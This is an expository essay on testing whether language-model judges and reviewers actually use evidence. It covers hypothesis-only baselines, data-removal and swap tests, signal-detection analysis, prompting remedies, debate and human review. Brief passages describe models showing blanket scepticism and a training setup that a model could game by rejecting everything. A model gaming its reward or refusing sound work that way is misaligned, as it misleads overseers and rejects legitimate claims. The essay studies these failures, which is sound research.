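
Deleting the measured difference and its interval from the seed-coating text leaves nothing to support the claim. A reviewer that still rates the claim as supported by the trial did not need the data for that verdict.

This test comes from research on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on ten collections of sentence pairs but showed them only the hypotheses. On six of the ten, the classifier did better than always giving the most common answer, which should not be possible without the premises. On SNLI, the largest collection, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the most common answer. The best system that read both sentences scored 89.3%.

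For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Their habits left clues to which type each sentence was. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that a classifier using only recurring word patterns in these sentences, called hypotheses, identified the type correctly 64.4% of the time.

FEVER, a large collection of claims for testing fact-checking programs, had the same problem. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, on the claims without the evidence. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the training claims that contained "did not" were labelled as refuted. Knowledge of the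 world contributed little, since a simpler classifier scored 57.3% starting from word meanings learned from other text and 54.1% starting from random numbers.

A system that scores well without seeing the evidence could ignore the evidence when it is provided, but the score doesn't prove that it does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that models given both sentences solved most of the edited examples that hypothesis-only models were bound to get wrong. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a model scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence. A low score without the evidence also doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a model that saw the hypothesis plus one word solved 15% of the SNLI examples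 that hypothesis-only models had failed.

These classifiers learned their clues from thousands of labelled examples. A language model used as a judge usually gets no such training, but it may already know the answer. For *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues collected 138 scientific claims from fact-checking sites and science news, then asked models and college students whether claims from this set were true, without showing them any evidence. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time and the students 71%. If GPT-4o gives the same verdict on such a claim after the data are removed, it may already know whether the claim is true. Invented trials avoid this problem, because no model can have read about them.

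The instructions must also say what the judge should answer when the data are missing, because researchers use different conventions. *SciLens* (2026) tells its model to mark a claim as refuted if the evidence lacks any central part of the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses "refuted" only for claims that the evidence contradicts, and "insufficient" when the evidence does not address the claim. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) groups missing evidence with contradiction, and uses "uncertain" for evidence that is relevant to the claim but does not settle it. A judge could therefore fail a removal test just because it follows a different convention from the tester's, or because the tester asked whether the coating works instead of whether this trial shows that it does.

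### Swapping in contrary data

Swapping the data leaves the judge with a complete text. In the seed trial, the tester keeps the claim but replaces the measured difference of 0.5 and its interval with a difference of 0.1 and its interval. A judge that uses the data should then reject the argument.

Schuster and colleagues built a test of this kind from FEVER. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that stated a contrary fact. In one example, Tim Roth is an English actor in the original pair and American in the new one. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four combinations, in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A system that reads only the claims can therefore do no better than guess.

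NSMN, then the leading system on FEVER, fell from 81.8% on the original examples to 58.7% on the new ones, and BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Guessing would give 50%. Although both systems received the evidence every time, much of their accuracy on the original examples had come from the claims. Retraining BERT to rely less on giveaway phrases added only 3.3 points. The best method listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66%.

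A judge that cannot weigh evidence can still pass a swap test by noticing that two numbers differ, such as a claimed difference of 0.5 and a measured difference of 0.1. A harder swap would keep the measured difference at 0.5 but widen the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 out to −0.3 to 1.3. The two numbers would still match, but by the formula for the seed trial, the support for the claim would drop from 20:1 to about 2:1.

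Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of existing tests in *When Verification Fails*. Test builders usually turn a true claim into a false one by changing its most noticeable part, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A judge that checks only that part then does as well as one that checks every part.

A swap can also make a judge that reads the evidence appear to ignore it. One of the altered FEVER passages says that the basketball player Magic Johnson played only for the Giants. A judge that rejects this passage has read it but treats it as false. In a long paper, the tester must also change every other sentence that depends on the swapped figure. Otherwise the judge may detect the inconsistency without considering whether the data support the claim.

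### Rewording while the data stay fixed

If only the wording changes, the verdict should stay the same. But it is difficult to change the wording without adding evidence. For example, if a technical version of the seed text adds that the plots were randomly assigned, the judge has a good reason to trust it more.

Formal logic makes this easier, because its rules guarantee that two wordings are equivalent. In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) used it to write arguments about genes and biological pathways. In one, every member of a certain pathway also belongs to a wider one, and the gene GP1BB belongs to the first, so it must belong to the second. They reworded seven basic patterns with negations and other logical changes to make 28. The premises contain everything the judge needs, so it has no measurements to interpret.

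They tested eight open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The best without worked examples was the instruction-trained version of Gemma 7B, which was right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was 70% on the easiest pattern and 23% on arguments of the form "A or B, not A, therefore B". Accuracy also varied considerably between equivalent wordings. Replacing the real gene names with invented ones made little difference, so the models were probably not relying on information about the genes from their training.

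Some of the low scores have little to do with logic. BioMistral, the only model with biomedical training, produced no output at all, and the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B answered 86% of the questions with irrelevant text. High consistency can be just as misleading. The base version of Gemma 7B answered "true" almost every time. It was right 42% of the time, but when the researchers altered whether the conclusion was true, it correctly changed its answer only 9% of the time. A rewording test therefore has to be paired with a test in which the right answer changes.

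Newer models do much better on simple logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms about general subjects, and six of the models were right more than 95% of the time. Such arguments may now be too easy to reveal differences between strong judges. Their conclusions also either follow or don't, whereas in most scientific arguments the evidence, such as a field trial, supports the claim to a degree.

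Liu and colleagues tested a change closer to technical style by rewriting 50 ordinary false claims from each of three subject areas in longer, more formal language. Models rejected about as many as before, so formal wording alone did not hide the errors, although 50 claims per area are too few to reveal a change of a few percentage points. They did not reword any true claims, so the test cannot show whether formal wording makes models more likely to accept them.

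### Crossing the link with the style

The swap and the rewording together give four seed texts, one for each combination of an intact or broken link and a plain or technical style. The 2008 neuroscience experiment had a similar design, presenting good and circular explanations with and without brain science. This design can show whether jargon changes how much the link matters to a judge.

Suppose testers invent many such trials, with different crops and treatments, and write 200 texts for each of the four combinations. A judge accepts them at these invented rates:

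| | Plain | Jargon | Effect of jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound link | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| Broken link | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Effect of the link | 40 points | 25 points | -15 points |

Breaking the link lowers an argument's acceptance by 40 points when the text is plain, but by only 25 when it uses jargon. The judge still uses the data, but jargon has reduced their effect by 15 points.

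The uncertainty in that 15 comes from all four cells. If the texts are independent, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} \approx 0.12,$$

or about 12 points. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The same rates give the judge's discriminability ($d'$) and decision criterion ($c$). With plain texts, it rejects 60% of the broken arguments and 20% of the sound ones. With jargon, it rejects 40% and 15%. So

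$$d'_{\text{plain}} = 0.25 + 0.84 \approx 1.10, \qquad d'_{\text{jargon}} = -0.25 + 1.04 \approx 0.78,$$

and $c$ falls from about -0.29 to -0.64. Jargon seems to have made the judge both more lenient and worse at telling sound arguments from broken ones.

The greater leniency is well established, since $c$ fell by 0.35 with a margin of about 0.19, but the loss of discriminability is not, because $d'$ fell by 0.31 with a margin of about 0.38. Although the 15-point drop in the effect of the link is clearly different from zero, leniency alone would account for some of it. If $c$ had fallen to -0.64 while $d'$ stayed at 1.10, the judge would have accepted about 88% of the sound jargon texts and 54% of the broken ones, and the effect of the link would still have shrunk from 40 points to about 34. Testers would need about 600 texts per cell to have a good chance of detecting a fall of 0.31 in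 $d'$.

These margins assume 800 unrelated texts. It is better to write each trial in all four versions, so that the comparison does not depend on which trials ended up in which cell. The testers should then calculate the change in the link's effect for each trial and base the margin on how much that change varies between trials. This usually gives a smaller margin. But writing ten variants of each of 20 trials is not as good as using 200 different trials, because the variants share the peculiarities of the original.

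### Controls

A difference between the cells can have causes other than jargon or the broken link. The test therefore needs several controls:

- Equal length. The auxin sentence makes the technical text longer, and padding alone raised readers' ratings in the 2015 neuroscience experiment. The plain text needs an extra sentence too, for instance on when the company sowed the plots.
- Fitting and unfitting jargon. One technical version should use terms from plant science and another should use terms from an unrelated field, since Pradhan and Goley found that models respond very differently to the two. Neither version should mention a method or measurement that would count as evidence.
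- Harmless edits. Any edit can change a verdict, so testers need to know how often the judge changes its mind after, say, a switch from American to British spelling. Dycke and Gurevych used edits of this kind as their baseline.
- Repeated runs. A judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Settings matter too. With randomness switched off, the smallest model Liu and colleagues tested was 59.5 points worse at rejecting subtle false claims than obvious ones, but at a high randomness setting the gap vanished. Extra runs of one text measure the judge's inconsistency and do not count as extra texts.
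- Expert checks. People who know the subject should confirm that each broken link is broken and each sound one is sound, without seeing which sentence changed. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a single author did the checking with the altered step in view, and still discarded 13 to 16% of the candidates.
- Credit only for naming the actual flaw. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check its own answers to difficult science questions. It rejected 75 wrong answers, but according to GPT-5-mini, which graded its reasons, it had found the actual error in only 19.

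The last control separates judges that find the flaw from judges that object to everything, but grading it requires a list of the flaws. The test still needs the sound texts, because a judge that names every possible flaw will sometimes name the right one.

### Real studies cited for false claims

Testers who write their own flawed texts know exactly what is wrong with them, but the invented flaws may differ from the mistakes people make in practice. Glockner and colleagues used real mistakes in MissciPlus, a collection of 114 arguments that each pair a false health claim with passages from the published study people cited to support it.

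They asked four models about 84 of the false claims, first with no evidence and then with the passages. For comparison, they used 100 true health claims from two other collections. The table shows how often each model called a claim true.

| Model | False claims, no evidence | False claims, with passages | True claims, no evidence | True claims, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 55.0% |
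| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% |

The models could already identify many of the claims as false, probably from fact-checking articles, but they often reversed their verdicts when shown a real study that seemed to support the claim. The evidence made them worse at telling true claims from false ones, since the rates in the table imply that $d'$ fell from about 1.8 to 0.7 for GPT-4 and from 1.9 to 1.0 for Llama 3. A removal test that recorded only whether the verdict changed would have correctly counted these models as using the data, but it would not have shown that they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

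The experiment doesn't show why the passages misled the models. The models may have accepted the faulty inference, or any scientific passage on the subject might have had the same effect. Testing the models with passages from a related study that nobody cited for the claim would help distinguish these explanations. The models are also old, and the true claims may differ from the false ones in other ways.

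Programs built to check scientific claims did no better. Glockner and colleagues trained several on existing collections, where the programs were right 82 to 91% of the time. On MissciPlus, the programs labelled 37 to 56% of the false claims as supported.

MissciPlus also shows why naming the flaw has to mean more than naming a type of flaw. When the researchers prompted models to look for fallacies, the models found them in 85 to 99% of the false claims but also in 78 to 99% of the true ones. In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's best prompt identified 52% of the known fallacies if naming the right type was enough. The figure dropped to 25% when its explanation also had to address the actual gap between the study and the claim. (Another model judged whether the explanation addressed the gap and was right only about 80% of the time, so the 25% is approximate.)

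### Claims with one unsupported part

Suppose the company says that its coating added 0.5 tonnes per hectare, with most of the gain on sandy soil. The trial found a gain of 0.5. The coated sandy plots had the highest yields, but the uncoated sandy plots yielded almost as much, so the coating helped more on clay. A judge that checks only the 0.5 will accept the claim. To see the error, it has to subtract the uncoated yields in the table from the coated ones.

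Liu and colleagues built several hundred claims of this kind from clinical trial reports and from tables and charts in computer science papers. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts a reader could take straight from the evidence, three relationships between those facts and three conclusions from the relationships. It then corrupted one relationship or conclusion and wrote a false claim that left all five facts intact.

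All eight proprietary models rejected fewer of these subtle false claims than of ordinary ones, in all three areas. The drop ranged from 2 points for GPT-5.4 on tables to 27 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. The table gives results for five of the models on clinical trials. Its last column is $d'$, calculated from the published rates, for telling true claims from subtle false ones.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Subtle false claims rejected | $d'$ |
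|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7% | 91.1% | 84.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 85.1% | 73.4% | 1.2 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the models differ in how strict they are, not in how well they reason. This fits Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which have nearly the same $d'$. Sonnet rejects many more of the subtle false claims, but it also rejects more of the true ones. The argument doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini, which is clearly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

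Some of the drop on subtle claims may come from a greater readiness to accept complex claims in general, rather than from models stopping after they check the most noticeable part. Liu and colleagues also tested true claims that combined several facts in the same way, and models accepted these more often than ordinary true claims.

Another experiment suggests that the models could find the relevant facts but not combine them. Giving them a list of the facts did not consistently help. They rejected more of the false claims when they were also told how the facts were related. When they were given the conclusions as well, they scored almost perfectly on trials and tables. However, each addition also gives away more of the answer.

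### From a passed test to a real paper

A judge that passes all these tests has shown that it can use data in short texts when someone asks it to check a claim. It may do worse on a full paper, which can also contain kinds of broken links that the tests did not include.

Even a reviewer that used the reported data perfectly would accept some bad papers. If a company made up its yields or published only the one trial that worked, the reported data would still support its claim.

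A balanced test can also overstate how reliable a judge's rejections will be when flaws are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound arguments and rejects 95% of broken ones, and 50 papers in 1,000 have a broken link behind their main claim. It will reject about 48 of those 50, but also about 48 of the 950 sound papers, so half of its rejections will be wrong.

Finally, testers keep only the cases with a clear answer. Most of the candidates Liu and colleagues discarded were ambiguous, often because they drew a broader conclusion that the evidence neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted. Real papers contain many such conclusions, and a judge's score on the remaining cases does not show how the judge would handle them.

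## What makes reviewers check the evidence

A remedy for misplaced trust should lower a reviewer's trust in unsupported claims more than in supported ones. A reviewer who distrusts everything will accept fewer bad arguments but also reject more good ones. By this standard, a detailed checklist helped several language models, while a general warning to be careful did little. Methods that compare each claim with its evidence look promising, but people have checked very few of their results.

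### Telling models to check the statistics

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions in their workplace chats, where a lone analyst cites either valid or impossible statistics. The first was a general caution to "think carefully and critically evaluate all sources". The second told the model to check that each source's statistics were internally consistent and to flag any that were not.

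The third was a checklist that required the model to ask whether the reported precision fits the sample size, whether any correlation is higher than such data allow, and whether the method suits the study. The model then had to give less weight to any source that failed, however authoritative it sounded. Because the questions match the flaws in the experiment, the researchers treat the checklist as a test of the most a prompt could achieve, not as a realistic defence. Still, the checklist includes none of the actual figures, and a careful statistical reviewer might ask the same questions of any paper.

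The general caution raised the analyst's weight by an average of only 0.01 when the statistics were impossible and 0.05 when they were valid. The table shows how the other two changed that weight.

| Model | Consistency instruction, impossible statistics | Consistency instruction, valid statistics | Checklist, impossible statistics | Checklist, valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | -0.24 | -0.05 | -0.39 | -0.18 |
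| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -0.15 | -0.17 | -0.45 | -0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | -0.04 | -0.03 | -0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | -0.04 | -0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | -0.19 | -0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | -0.19 | -0.15 | -0.22 | -0.04 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism. This is fair for most of the models given the consistency instruction, which either barely reacted or lost about as much trust in valid statistics as in impossible ones, but Opus 4.5 is a clear exception.

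With the checklist, the average gap between the weight given to the analyst when the statistics were valid and when they were impossible grew from about 0.04 to 0.18 across the six models, and it grew for every model. Opus 4.5 cut the analyst's weight from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also cut it more when the statistics were impossible.

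The researchers conclude otherwise because they use a stricter test, which requires trust in impossible statistics to fall and trust in valid ones to rise. Opus 4.5 fails this test because it also trusted the honest analyst less. But nobody knows how much weight an honest analyst deserves when three other sources disagree with him. A weight of 0.50 is still twice what plain averaging would give him and may well be more sensible than 0.68.

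Qwen and OLMo failed in a different way. The checklist made them better at separating valid from impossible statistics, yet the analyst with impossible ones had more influence than before. Using the checklist with Qwen to guard against made-up figures would therefore have made the problem worse. Perhaps a list of statistical questions draws a model's attention to the only source that offers any statistics.

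These changes have no reported error margins. In the same researchers' comparison of OLMo versions, the gap between valid and impossible statistics had a margin of about 0.03. If the prompting runs were of similar size, a change in the gap would have a margin of about 0.04, so OLMo's improvement of 0.05 is doubtful and the other five are probably real. The averages also include marketing, where the models could hardly ever identify the flaw even when they looked for it, so the gains in some other domains may be larger than average.

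### Stricter instructions and answering first

In JUPE, the test with questions about images, most judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when an explanation came with them. Cai and colleagues tried five prompt changes on ten judges, using persuasive explanations. The two that worked best were telling the judge to decide conservatively and telling it to answer the question itself before judging the candidate answer.

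Compared with explanations alone, the conservative instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and answering first raised it by 13%. The researchers also report that judges accepted 11% and 12% more right answers, respectively, but this comparison is with judges who saw no explanation. Explanations alone had already raised the acceptance of right answers by about 14% across all 14 judges, so adding the prompts probably lowered it slightly.

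If the ten judges resembled the full set of 14, then by a rough calculation the conservative instruction would have raised the rejection of wrong answers from about 30% to 37%, and of right answers from 13% to 15%. The judges rejected 42% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, so the instruction would have reversed a bit more than half of the drop caused by the explanations.

A stricter threshold alone would produce much the same pattern as the gain of seven points against a loss of two, even though that pattern looks selective. If the decision criterion ($c$) rose by the same amount and discriminability ($d'$) did not change, the judges would reject about 35% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. The estimates are too close to those figures to show that the judges had started to look harder at the images.

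The effect of the conservative instruction also varied widely between judges. It raised the rate at which Gemma 3 12B rejected wrong answers by 22.7 points, to above its rate without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5 8B's rate by 1.0 point. Cai and colleagues advise testing each model separately, which seems right. The test should include right answers, because Gemma's gain would be of little use if it also rejected right answers that much more often.

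Asking the judge to answer first is more specific than urging caution, because it gives the judge its own answer to compare with the candidate answer. This comparison is useful only if the explanation has not already shaped the judge's answer, so the safest version would withhold the explanation until the judge has committed to one. The explanation might still sway the judge afterward, as explanations did even on JUPE's easy questions.

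A reviewer of a scientific argument could see the data before the claim. A tester would show it only the measured difference of 0.1 tonnes and the interval from -0.3 to 0.5, and ask for the strongest claim these figures support. A competent reviewer would answer that the trial found no clear effect. When it then read the company's claim of 0.5 tonnes, it would have to explain why its own answer was different. This approach is an extrapolation from questions about images.

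### People who try to explain it themselves

People are also less swayed by jargon after they try to explain a phenomenon themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo had 512 people read and rate two circular explanations, one plain and one with added jargon. They then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points on the seven-point scale, while satisfaction with the plain version rose by 0.13. The advantage of jargon shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

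After writing an explanation, the participants also noticed more gaps in the jargon version, but not in the plain one. This makes sense if the jargon had seemed to supply a missing step, because someone who tries to write the explanation has to produce that step and finds that she can't. Participants' estimates of how well they could explain the subject also became more realistic, falling among those who had read the jargon version and rising among those who had read the plain one.

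In JUPE the judge answers before it gives a verdict, whereas these people read and rated the explanation before trying to write their own. Trying to write an explanation also shows a person what she does not know. A language model may not get that benefit, because it can write a fluent explanation whether or not it has a good reason, as GPT-5.4 mini did for the wrong answers in JUPE.

All the explanations in that experiment were circular, so it cannot show whether the exercise lowers satisfaction with poor explanations more than with good ones. Another of the experiments can. Cruz and Lombrozo gave 1,026 people either circular or complete explanations, asked a follow-up question that only the complete ones answered, and then had them rate the explanations again. These average satisfaction ratings follow from the published coefficients:

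| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

The question reduced the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations, as the researchers had predicted, but it did not help people tell good explanations from empty ones. Among explanations with jargon, the complete ones were ahead by 0.68 points before the question and 0.70 after it. Among plain explanations, their lead shrank from 1.43 points to 1.19.

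Some of this may be chance. Different people read the circular and the complete explanations, and the drop for complete explanations with jargon was not clearly larger than the drop for those without it. But satisfaction with complete explanations fell overall, even though they answered the question and the researchers had expected no drop. The exercise seems to remove the appeal of jargon, but there is no sign that it makes people better judges of content.

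### Scoring each claim against its evidence

The remedies so far leave it to the reviewer to find the link between the data and the claim. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, make the link explicit. They collected 872 machine learning papers submitted to two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, choosing papers to which all the human reviewers had given the same overall score. A panel of eight language models then worked through each paper in three steps:

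1. Pick out the sentences in the abstract and introduction that state the authors' own claims. This gave 10,641 claims.
2. Find the sentences, tables and figures in the rest of the paper that support each claim.
3. Score how far the wording of the claim goes beyond that evidence, from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one.

The models settled the first two steps by majority vote. For the third, each model scored the claim from the paper alone, then again with each human review added. The average of all these scores was the reference for testing. The researchers then trained smaller models to retrieve the evidence and produce a score with a short justification.

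After training, the best model retrieved 48% of the supporting passages in its top 20 results, up from 41% before. The published figures suggest that many claims had more than 20 such passages, so even a perfect ranking would have missed some.

A more basic problem is that the search is for supporting evidence. A search for support for the seed company's claim about sandy soil would find the high yields of the coated sandy plots, but it could easily miss the uncoated sandy plots, which show that the claim is wrong. A reviewer needs the relevant evidence, whether it supports or contradicts the claim.

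The scores meet the standard of selectivity, at least against the panel's opinion. The best of the trained models was a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. Its scores correlated 0.65 with the reference scores, up from 0.43 before training. GPT-5 mini reached 0.59 with no special training. Blanket scepticism cannot explain these results, because a model that gave every claim the same low score would show no correlation.

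To check the panel's automated scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level training rated 30 of the 10,641 claims together with their evidence. Their agreement with the panel, corrected for chance, was 0.62. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but 30 claims is a very small sample. If the panel gave well-written papers too much credit, a model trained on the panel's scores would learn to do the same, and its scores would still correlate well with the panel's.

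Showing the panel the human reviews raised its scores by only 0.028 on average. Scores tended to rise for claims that had looked well supported and to fall slightly for claims that had looked badly overstated. James and colleagues see this as better calibration, but it could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time. In either case, the reviews did not make the panel more selective about which claims it doubted. The models did agree with each other more after seeing the reviews, but that is useful only if the scores they agree on are right.

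The researchers also reworded one claim in several ways while keeping the evidence, which consisted of measurements and plots, the same. The claim was about embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. A version saying that the researchers "formally prove" that the embeddings converge at a point scored 0.85. A cautious version that referred to observations and called the movement "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

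Those scores are correct, because a plot doesn't formally prove a claim. But a model that had only learned to penalise the word "prove" would give the same scores. To find out whether the model is checking the evidence, a tester would keep the claim and change the evidence instead. If the paper did contain a valid proof, the score for "formally prove" should drop sharply.

### Debate with quotations

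In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models defend different answers to questions about long texts that the judge could not read. The models could quote from the texts, and a program marked which quotations were real. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

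The judge had to choose one of two answers, so it could not improve its score by becoming more suspicious in general. The gain is therefore good evidence of better judgment, though part of the gain must come from seeing passages of a text that the judge otherwise knew nothing about.

A verified quotation also shows only that the words are in the source, not that they support the claim. The false health claims that Glockner and colleagues studied came with passages from real papers. For a scientific argument, the opponent is therefore more important than the quotation check. If one debater quotes a study of cell cultures in support of a cure, the other can point out that no patient took the drug.

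*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) later extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using models as judges, and found more mixed results. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. Compared with a judge that answered alone, debate helped on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. A reviewer can see the whole paper, so the results on those other tasks are probably the better guide to what debate would add. Both experiments used models that are now old.

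### Training on flawed arguments

Pradhan and Goley have not tested their proposal to train models on problems with false premises. The closest tested approach is the training in *RIGOURATE*, which used examples of both well-supported and poorly supported claims. The improvement held on papers outside the training set, including papers from NeurIPS, a conference the researchers had excluded from training entirely, but all of these were machine learning papers.

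How well a model checks evidence probably depends a good deal on what it learns to imitate. OpenReviewer-8B learned from whole human reviews and caught almost no planted errors, while a model of the same size learned from *RIGOURATE* to rank claims by how well the evidence supports them. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but scores for individual claims may teach a model more about evidence than whole reviews do.

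Training on false premises could also produce the blanket scepticism it is meant to avoid. If nine in ten training problems had a false premise, a model could earn 90% of the reward by rejecting everything. The training set would need plenty of sound problems, with a reward for accepting them. The test would need kinds of flaw that were absent from training, because a model trained on many impossibly narrow intervals may learn to spot only that flaw.

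### Sharing the work with human reviewers

James and colleagues say that their system should assist peer review rather than replace it, and that a high overstatement score should prompt a closer look by a person, not a rejection. They note that machine learning conferences already use language models to help with reproducibility checks and the quality of reviews, but not to influence editorial decisions. Their recommendation does not show that reviewers who have the scores make better decisions.

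An invented example shows what such a division of labour could achieve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers have a broken link behind their main claim, and a model flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound papers. It flags 40 broken papers and 95 sound ones, so rejecting every flagged paper would mean rejecting more than twice as many sound papers as broken ones. Suppose a person then reads the 135 flagged papers and judges 90% of each group correctly. She rejects 36 of the broken papers and only 9 or 10 of the sound ones. The model doesn't flag the other 10 broken papers, so she never examines them closely.

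Having a reviewer check the papers a model flags works because she removes most of the model's false alarms, but this depends on the two making different mistakes. If the model flagged a sound paper because its plain style looked amateurish, a reviewer with the same prejudice would confirm the error. She might also adopt the model's reasons. It is safer for her to examine the claim and its evidence before she sees the model's output.

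A reviewer also needs to know where to look. Most reviewers of the invented migraine trial missed its unsupported conclusions. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators saw the altered sentences highlighted, and they judged most of the alterations harmful. A system that points to one claim and the passages behind it should therefore be more useful to a person than one that gives the whole paper a low score.

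People still have to do some of the checking, because made-up data and omissions are hard to detect from the paper alone. An editor can ask for the raw yields and the plan the company filed before the trial.
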